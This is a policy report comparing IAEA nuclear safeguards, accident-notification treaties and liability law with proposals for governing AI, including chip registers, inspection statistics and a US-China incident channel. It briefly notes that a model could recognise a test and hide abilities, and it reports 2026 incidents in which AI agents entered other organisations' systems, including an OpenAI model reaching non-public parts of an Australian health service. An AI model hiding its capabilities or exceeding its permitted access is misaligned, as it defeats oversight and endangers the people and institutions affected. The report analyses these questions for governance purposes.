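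The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, so they had missed about 17 checks.

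Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening more attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that the IAEA would keep inspection data confidential, the Associated Press reported. Western governments answered that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning and that Iran had no right to suspend its obligations. Whatever Iran's motives, the safeguards system has a real weakness, because a state that believes an enemy will use inspectors' findings to choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out, even if it is not building a bomb.

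The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which inspectors had no power to do. But before the attacks, other governments knew roughly how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where it was, and seventeen months after them, they no longer knew either with confidence.

### Counting the bombs that nobody built

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. It is reasonable to give safeguards some of the credit, but nobody can know how many countries would have built bombs without inspections. Many countries also had American protection, could not afford a weapons programme or never wanted one. Suppliers restricted exports of sensitive equipment, and the United States put pressure on allies that showed an interest in building weapons.

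The known violations are a poor guide to how often safeguards succeed. A government that considers cheating and decides against it usually leaves no public record, and neither does one that cheats without being caught. A detection rate based on the known cases would leave out both groups.

The evidence about how states have cheated is better. No state is publicly known to have made a bomb from declared material while inspectors were still checking it. Iraq built secret plants, and North Korea expelled the inspectors before it reprocessed the fuel they had been monitoring. This suggests that counting and measuring declared material makes it an unattractive source for a bomb, but both governments found another route rather than giving up. Accurate accounting also does not make a reactor less likely to melt down.

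Inspections might also prevent bombs by reassuring neighbours. Argentina and Brazil both developed enrichment technology outside comprehensive safeguards, and each had reason to fear that the other wanted a weapon. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material and agreed to let the IAEA inspect it too. Neither built a bomb. But both countries had replaced military rule with civilian governments in the 1980s, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's nuclear sites before the formal inspections started. The inspections may have helped the two governments trust each other, or they may have been possible only because that trust already existed.

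## Whether nuclear safeguards can be adapted to AI

Inspectors could probably count AI chips and monitor large data centres much as the IAEA keeps track of uranium. They would find it harder to track trained models, which anyone can copy, and new ideas for training better ones. Like the IAEA, they would depend on governments to act when they found a violation. Proposals for AI safeguards range from a public database to a worldwide halt, and a risk large enough to justify the database might be far too small to justify the halt.

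### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover four problem areas: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within one country.

Works on the early nuclear era often discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Works on rivalry between states apply ideas from nuclear deterrence, and one suggests that states could discourage each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. Works on domestic rules are more optimistic, and some recommend that AI developers, like nuclear operators,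 should have to show that their risks are below a set limit.

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" comes up often, but most analyses stress its limits, and many researchers advise against copying any single institution. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and warnings from approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a modest conclusion, because a comparison can help people think without giving inspectors anything to measure. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, so the review may underrepresent people who reject it outright.

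### Uranium, chips, weights and algorithms

Developers use chips and training algorithms to produce a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Only the chips closely resemble nuclear material.

| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few plants can make it | Few companies can make them | Expensive to train, cheap to copy | None once published |
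| Detection | Radiation and tiny traces | Sales records and, in large clusters, heavy power use | Fit on a portable drive | May exist only in someone's head |
| Copying | Impossible | Needs a highly advanced factory | Easy | Easy for an expert |
| Main owners | States and licensed operators | Private companies | Companies, or anyone if published | Companies and researchers |

AI chips may even be easier to control at the source than nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore phones and laptops.

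But controls on chips do not cover the models people have already trained with them. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, inspectors cannot recover every copy. A state that steals 25 kg of highly enriched uranium gets roughly one bomb, whereas someone who steals a model can run it on as many computers as they can find.

Misuse of chips is also harder to detect than misuse of nuclear material. To build a bomb, a state has to move nuclear material out of a civilian plant or process it differently. A company can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work without touching it, so a camera pointed at the rack would not show the change.

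Judging what a model can do is harder still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that someone checking an AI system's abilities has to be as capable as the system, a requirement that nuclear inspectors do not face. A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb, but a model that recognises a test could hide an ability that its inspector does not know how to look for.

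### Which inspection tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec considered how complex each would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want to introduce it and how soon they could. The paper discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility | Main reason |
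|---|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research and other public information | The same, for AI models and chips | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports from states | Extra disclosures by AI companies | Medium | Companies already publish some safety information but could refuse to add more |
| List of all nuclear material at a site | List of all hardware in a data centre | Low | No international body has the power to demand it |

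Krawec rates the tools by how easy they would be to introduce, not by how well they would expose cheating. The hardware list gets the lowest rating even though it would give inspectors the most to check. A company hiding a training run would be unlikely to announce it or report it voluntarily. The easier tools could still help inspectors check a hardware list. For example, shipping records might show that a company had bought more chips than it declared.

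Many other IAEA tools rely on measuring nuclear material and have no obvious AI equivalent. Environmental sampling is one example, because a training run leaves no particles in the building.

### What a compute inspectorate would do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's two questions, whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. For compute, inspectors would have to check what the declared chips are doing and look for undeclared chips.

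Nuclear-style safeguards for AI would begin with a register of advanced chips. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique identity and recording every transfer from the factory to its destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would have to explain why.

A register of new chips would miss those already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that governments search for them using sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and data on electricity use. Belfield projected that a data centre for the largest training runs of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But 400 chips need only about half a megawatt, which would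 not stand out in an industrial district.

Some verification methods do not require the consent of the state being checked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that need little or no access, such as satellite surveillance, from inspections that the suspected state must approve and from methods that depend on rules about the hardware. A state that refused to admit inspectors would still find it hard to hide a 5-gigawatt power supply from a satellite.

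Inspectors could check declared chips remotely by sending a coded question to a random chip. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared job or that someone had moved it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip 3,000 km further away must take at least 20 milliseconds longer to reply. Manufacturers would need years to build secure versions of these features into chips, and the MIRI researchers would initially give inspectors continuous physical access instead.

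Companies would worry that inspections might expose their secrets. According to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied for this reason in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify AI agreements and argues that research now could reduce the cost and the security concerns. But Harack expects severe political difficulty in regulating mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Governments would probably be more willing to let inspectors into a commercial data centre than to let them examine the software in their drones.

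### How many chips to check

Suppose the register lists a million chips and a company is misusing 1% of them. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an innocent chip, so the chance that *n* checks all miss the misuse is 0.99ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

About 300 checks therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. The number would be almost the same for ten million chips, as long as 1% of them were misused.

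The result assumes that checks always detect misuse. If they detect it half the time, inspectors need about 600 checks, and if they detect it one time in ten, inspectors need about 3,000. If a company can disguise forbidden training as ordinary work, no number of checks will be enough. If 1% of checks on chips doing permitted work wrongly suggested misuse, 3,000 such checks would also produce about 30 false alarms.

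Inspectors also have to arrive in time. An H100, an Nvidia chip common in data centres, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second when training efficiently. At that speed, the 10,000 misused chips could complete a training run at the MIRI proposal's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about 28 hours. Inspectors who came a week later would find nothing unless the chips kept secure records.

The AI equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity would be the number of chips needed to finish a forbidden training run between inspections. The table assumes monthly inspections and a register of a million H100s.

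| Size of secret run, in calculations | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 38,600 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,860 | 780 |
| 10²⁴ | 386 | 7,800 |

Inspectors could visit 80 chips in person, but checking 7,800 a month would require doing most checks remotely. Random checks would also never find a smuggled chip, because it would not be on the register.

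### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A limit on compute gets weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. The MIRI proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *a* each year, the time until someone could produce a now-forbidden model without any monitoring is:

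t = ln(100) / ln(a)

Estimates of *a* vary widely. The MIRI researchers use a historical rate of about three, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about six. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a range of 16 to 60 for developers catching up with an existing model. One reader objected that the high figures depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute inefficiently. The reader accepted that later models could match these with far less compute, which an inspector would need to worry about.

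The proposal would also let people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. The last column shows how long the same chips would need to produce an equally capable model after algorithms had improved for two years.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time until 10²² calculations are enough | Training time on 16 chips after two years |
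|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 80 days |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 20 days |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3 days |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 5 hours |

Compute was also a better guide to ability when lawmakers first adopted it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that initial training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now gain much of a model's ability in other ways, such as training it on another model's output, and the rules often don't count the compute this takes.

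Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The MIRI researchers consider that unacceptable and propose banning research into better algorithms instead. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce the ban. Enforcing it would go well beyond the IAEA's work, which is mainly to account for material and equipment. It would be harder still if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

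### From a forum to a halt

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an international authority for superintelligent AI, modelled on the IAEA, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating*. OpenAI returned to the idea in June 2026, when *Built for broad benefit* called for an organisation that could help the world coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

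In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A senior OpenAI executive had said in May that China could be a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

Such a forum could make accidents less likely by discouraging companies from racing and neglecting safety. But standards and access to technology would do little to expose a secret project. Rivals might also object to American leadership, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could gain too much influence over an AI institution, and OpenAI would help design a body that oversees the company.

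Belfield's agency would grow in phases. Government AI institutes would first test models and agree on common methods, then check whether companies kept their promises, and only later inspect data centres. Belfield defends this slow start by noting that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections. A separate agreement would stop members from selling advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. Because chips become outdated within a few years, buyers would have a continuing reason to comply.

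This design could reduce accidents through common standards, and misuse by making models harder to steal. It would do less about secret breaches by major powers, because Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies without China. Countries denied chips might also call the system unfair, as many have said of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield's proposal also relied partly on an American executive order on AI that is no longer in force.

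The MIRI researchers propose that the United States and China jointly lead a halt from the start. It would last, perhaps for decades, until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing models, but new models would have to be trained with less compute than some models released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work.

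A halt would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which would lower the chance of an accident and prevent misuse. Inspectors would look for secret breaches. The researchers acknowledge that a halt would delay useful technology, might leak secrets and could help authoritarian governments, but they think uncontrolled development is more dangerous in all the ways that matter most. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

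An agreement between two powers might allow stricter inspections than a global one. *Who watches the watchers*, a study of past arms control agreements, found that two-party agreements concentrated on inspection, while broader ones gave members more chances to consult but weaker powers to inspect. But under a two-party agreement, most countries would have no say in rules that affected them.

Supporters of a global body include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), they argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that called for an international AI safety body in 2023, and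 she had already repeated that call in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

Chemical weapons are in some ways a closer precedent for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies make many chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. The past success of weapons controls is a reason to try something similar for AI, but it does not show which AI risks an international body could reduce. A body that shares warnings about accidents needs much less authority than one that looks for secret training runs.

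### Finding a breach and stopping it

Some critics doubt that inspectors could find violations. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that bomb materials leave measurable traces, while AI is software that people can spread widely. They wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and warned that controlling it too quickly could do harm. They preferred a body like the UN's climate panel to assess the evidence, and product checks like those for American medicines.

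The argument about software holds for published models but is weaker for large training runs, which need data centres that inspectors can see. The incidents of 2026 provide more evidence that AI agents can break rules, though not that they can cause a catastrophe. Checks on products would make accidents less likely, but a state training a model in secret would not submit it for approval.

Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said that verifying a comprehensive ban was "practically impossible" technically, citing the secrecy of advanced projects and the large number of users, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The number of users is much less of a problem for a limit on giant training runs than for a ban on AI applications, but secrecy is a problem for both. This was Kozyulin's personal assessment,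 not a statement of Russian policy.

Even inspectors who find a violation may be unable to stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI agency, like the IAEA, would depend on states' consent and lack enforcement powers. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives examples from Iran and from the chemical weapons ban. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the ban, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action at the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

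The United States and China could likewise use their vetoes to escape punishment for a secret training run. Wasil still thinks verification is valuable and says an agreement does not have to last forever. It could give researchers ten or thirty years to learn how to control advanced AI.

Another problem is that inspectors cannot easily measure what a government or company has decided to do. Writing while Iran was under attack, Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the bombing happened even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. The United States and Israel reportedly disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, AI inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but miss a company's decision to turn off an important safety feature.

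Governments might also have little time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which gave diplomats time to act. Brundage suggests that a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows. AI auditors could react faster than people, but governments would first need to trust those auditors.

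Brundage nevertheless supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. Such an agency might be most useful where countries already want the same thing, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Inspections could reassure each country that the others were doing their part.

### How large the risk would have to be

The MIRI researchers argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should justify a halt. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 800 million lives. But many forecasts are much lower, which raises the question of how small the risk could be before a halt did more harm than it prevented.

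At $2 million per life, the value used earlier for two rival states, the death of everyone alive would cost $16,000 trillion, and an attack that killed a million people would cost $2 trillion. The table shows how far each measure would have to lower the probability of disaster to be worth its cost. The costs are assumptions for a ten-year period. For the halt, they include $10 trillion in lost income and ten million deaths that AI-designed medicines would have prevented.

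| Measure | Mainly reduces the chance of | Assumed cost | Cut needed in the chance that everyone dies | Cut needed in the chance that a million people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | Secret breach, slightly | $100 million | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Forum for shared standards | Accident | $1 billion | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Inspectorate for chips and data centres | Accident, theft and secret breach | $100 billion | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 20 |
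| Worldwide halt | Accident, misuse and secret breach | $30 trillion | 1 in 530 | Never worthwhile |

If a halt removed half the risk of extinction, the risk over the decade would have to be at least 0.38% to justify it. A 10% risk would be more than 25 times that threshold. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% by 2100, which is about 0.39% per decade if the risk is constant, almost exactly at the threshold. The superforecasters' median is about 0.05% per decade, far below it.

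These results depend heavily on the assumed costs, which may understate the dangers of a halt. If enforcing a halt created a 10% chance of a war that killed 100 million people, the expected cost would rise by $20 trillion and the break-even risk by two-thirds. A halt would also only postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to make AI safer. On the other hand, if future generations were counted, a much smaller risk would justify a halt.

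An inspectorate is easier to justify financially, but that calculation leaves out the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. Governments could limit both losses by inspecting only the largest data centres, but they would then miss smaller projects. Registering new chips would be less intrusive than inspections or a halt. If governments delayed registration and later decided they needed stronger controls, they would have many more untracked chips to find.

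## Accident notification, liability and insurance

Some nuclear agreements work without inspections to catch cheating. States have promised to warn each other of accidents and have passed laws that settle in advance who pays for the damage. These measures require less of governments than inspections do, because governments don't have to open their laboratories to rivals. Both measures have AI counterparts, though so far these are mostly promises and proposals.

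### Early warning after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected unusual radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. On 26 September, members of the IAEA adopted two treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance.

Under the notification convention, a state must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. It must tell the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then send them information that would help them protect people, such as the likely cause, the size and composition of the release, weather forecasts and radiation measurements. An accident like Three Mile Island, whose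 effects stayed within one country, would probably not meet this test. The duty to report also doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would report them voluntarily.

The assistance convention lets a state ask others for help with a nuclear emergency. They must answer promptly but may refuse. In 1987 Brazil sought help through the IAEA after scavengers in Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, causing an accident that killed four people.

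Neither treaty penalizes a state for failing to report an accident, and the state where the accident happens decides whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied having an accident and no other country reported one. The amounts in Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government that did not report the release could argue that it had no duty to do so.

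A government deciding whether to report has to compare the embarrassment of admitting an accident, *A*, with the larger cost of being caught hiding it, *H*. If *q* is the chance of exposure, and nothing else matters, it will report when:

A < qH

If an operator would lose three times as much by being found out as by admitting an accident, it does better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. Radiation makes that chance high, as the Soviet government found within two days of the Chernobyl accident. An AI incident might leave traces only in a company's own records, so the chance of discovery could be lower.

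### The American and Chinese alert channel

On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Six days later, both governments said they had agreed to create a channel. The official Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers the channel in one sentence.

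The table compares that channel with the nuclear convention.

| | Nuclear notification convention | US–China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | A "serious incident", with no published definition |
| What the state must say | Time, place, likely cause, size of release, protective measures | Nothing published |
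| Who hears of it | States at risk and the IAEA | The other government |
| Can others detect the incident themselves? | Usually, from radiation | Often not |

In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

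An alert could help most when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into a Chinese power grid's computers. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American machines. The US government could quickly call to say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The call is more believable if it includes facts that Chinese engineers can check and use, such as the addresses the agents are operating from and a way to block them. The nuclear convention's list of required information serves a similar purpose.

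A channel between Washington and Beijing would also not warn other countries affected by an accident. It would not have warned Australia about an incident in June 2026, when OpenAI says one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal OpenAI exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

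One precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up under a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that people often propose it as a model for AI. The American centre and its counterpart in Moscow are staffed around the clock, and most of their messages are routine, such as advance notice of missile tests, so officials know the format and the people at the other end before anything goes wrong. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also calls for regular contact before a crisis. A channel reserved for grave AI incidents might go unused for years, and the first message would go to people who had never handled one.

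Mistrust may keep the US and China from using the alert system regularly. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This separate promise does not fill the gaps in the alert system.

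### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, when manufacturers and insurers were unwilling to risk unlimited claims from a reactor accident. Western European countries followed with the Paris Convention in 1960, and the IAEA's members with the Vienna Convention in 1963. Under both conventions, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Only the operator is liable, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and the operator must hold insurance or another financial guarantee.

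The American law has a similar result. Courts can hold other companies liable, but the operator's cover also pays for any damages they owe.

| | Liability | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Capped at about $16 billion per accident | $500 million of insurance per site, then up to about $166 million per reactor from all operators |
| Paris Convention, as revised | At least €700 million, and countries may set more or no limit | Operator's insurance, with public money above it in many member countries |
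| Vienna Convention, as revised | At least 300 million IMF currency units, roughly $400 million | Operator's insurance, topped up by the state if it falls short |

Nuclear liability rules have worked for modest accidents. American insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, far below the liability cap. The rules failed after Chernobyl because the Soviet Union had joined neither international liability convention, so foreign farmers who lost crops had no claim under them.

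Japan did not cap liability, but it required cover of only 120 billion yen for a site like Fukushima Daiichi. The operator, Tepco, has paid more than 11 trillion yen in compensation since the accident there, about 90 times as much. It could pay only because the government lent it money and took control of the company.

### What a cap does to incentives

Suppose the worst accident at a plant would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the law caps liability at $10 billion. The operator would then be liable for 1% of the damage. If the annual chance of that accident is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year for society and $100,000 for the operator. A new safety system that halved the chance would be worth $5 million a year to society, but an operator who thought only about liability would pay at most $50,000 a year for it.

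The liability cap weakens the operator's incentive to prevent the rare, enormous accidents that are hardest to learn from. It does not weaken the incentive to prevent an accident that causes $5 billion of damage, because the operator is liable for all of it.

Removing the cap would have a limited effect, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A company worth $50 billion would still face only 5% of a $1 trillion loss. The gap could be far wider for AI. If everyone alive died, nobody would be left to sue, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay only one part in 16,000 of the $16,000 trillion loss assumed earlier.

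Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident destroys an expensive reactor, and regulators can close a plant that ignores their rules. The American insurance pool also gives operators an interest in each other's safety, because a disaster at one reactor would cost the owners of every other reactor money. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. A similar pool for AI would make each leading developer pay for its rivals' accidents, and might make developers less tolerant of careless competitors.

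### Liability and insurance for AI

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looked for lessons for AI in nuclear liability, vaccine compensation, financial crises and environmental law. She identified several features that might transfer, including strict liability (under which victims need not prove fault), shared compensation funds, and a rule that directs claims to one party. She did not propose a particular institution because she thought rivalry between states made a binding agreement unlikely.

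Directing claims to one party is harder for AI than for nuclear power, where each reactor has a licensed operator. In one of Tran's examples, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local company is easier to sue, but it may be too small to pay and unable to fix a flaw in the underlying model. Claims could instead go to the American developer, which has more money and knowledge but cannot control what others do with a model they have downloaded.

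Insurers have begun to cover some ordinary AI failures, such as financial losses from a chatbot's false statements. For disasters too large for insurers to cover, Tran points to nuclear accidents, where the state acts as reinsurer of last resort and pays once private cover runs out. She questions whether taxpayers should do this for AI companies. Governments have supported vaccines and nuclear energy partly because the public benefits, but the public benefit of a private company's chatbot is less clear. A free guarantee would also weaken companies' incentive to be careful, just as a liability cap does. Governments could reduce this problem by charging developers a fee that rises with the danger of their systems.

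The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, he argues that an auditor chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer risks its own money if it misjudges the danger. But an insurer doesn't pay for losses above its policy limit, so if that limit is $10 billion, it has no financial reason to distinguish between a $10 billion disaster and human extinction.

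In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts could make a company pay extra damages after a small accident that might have been a catastrophe. Suppose there are 1,000 small incidents for every catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for each small incident, the company would bear the expected cost of the catastrophe while it could still pay. But courts would need to know the ratio of small incidents to catastrophes, and nobody knows it for AI.

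### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. In response, Congress created a programme in 2002 in which the government shares the largest losses. The Treasury now collects data from insurers in the programme, including estimates of what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

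In such an exercise, the Treasury might describe an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down several hospitals and a regional power grid for two weeks. Insurers would add up the claims they would face under their policies. The total could reveal a danger that no single insurer had noticed, such as thousands of customers who rely on the same AI provider and would all claim at once. Officials could also see how much of the loss was uninsured.

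The exercise would measure impact much better than probability. An insurer can estimate the cost of a power cut without knowing how likely it is, but needs both figures to set a premium. If the scenario costs $50 billion, the fair annual premium before expenses is $500 million at a 1% annual chance and $5 million at 0.01%. The cost estimates would still help a government decide how large a guarantee to offer. They would be least useful for extinction, where insured losses would be a negligible fraction of the harm.

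### Whether agreement needs a disaster

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. They wrote that the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights and training. Better-designed summits would not change these interests, but a disaster might make doing nothing more politically damaging than cooperating.

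They want governments to prepare for a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing which risks are unacceptable and giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. In their case studies, governments responded best when they could use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

The Option Space, a newsletter, reached a similar conclusion by comparing historical "warning shots", events that draw attention to a larger future danger.

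| Event | Harm to other countries | What was ready | International response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Negligible | Voluntary IAEA standards | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Potentially worldwide | A UN forum and substitute chemicals | Binding limits in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | The IAEA and its experts | Two binding conventions in five months |
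| Fukushima, 2011 | Limited | The IAEA and existing conventions | A non-binding action plan |

Severity alone does not explain the differences, since Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. It mattered more that Chernobyl's harm plainly crossed borders and that both Cold War blocs already trusted the IAEA. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on accident reporting and assistance in the two years before the disaster, which gave negotiators a starting point. These cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, and crises that produced no agreement are less likely to become well known.

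An AI disaster might not meet the same conditions. Investigators could take months to establish whether an AI system, a criminal or a hostile state had caused a blackout, and governments could blame each other in the meantime. No AI body has the IAEA's standing or its decades of shared technical work.

States have also acted before any disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on a continent where nobody had fought a war, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The Price-Anderson Act became law five weeks before a serious fire at the Windscale reactor in England.

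These examples show that governments sometimes act without a catastrophe, but most of the measures required states to give up only things they did not yet have or badly want. The American nuclear industry wanted the Price-Anderson Act because it limited what companies might have to pay. Limits on frontier AI are different because governments and companies expect great benefits from the technology. An alert channel requires them to give up much less, which helps explain why the United States and China could agree to one in September 2026 while Trump was still refusing to slow development. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, but no disaster had occurred.

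### When the first disaster cannot be undone

Waiting for a crisis works only if people survive it with the power to change course. Suppose that each year there is a small chance *a* of a survivable AI disaster and a small chance *b* of one that nobody can undo. A survivable disaster leads to effective controls only a fraction *r* of the time. If these chances stay constant, the probability that the irreversible disaster comes before effective controls is about:

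P = b / (b + ra)

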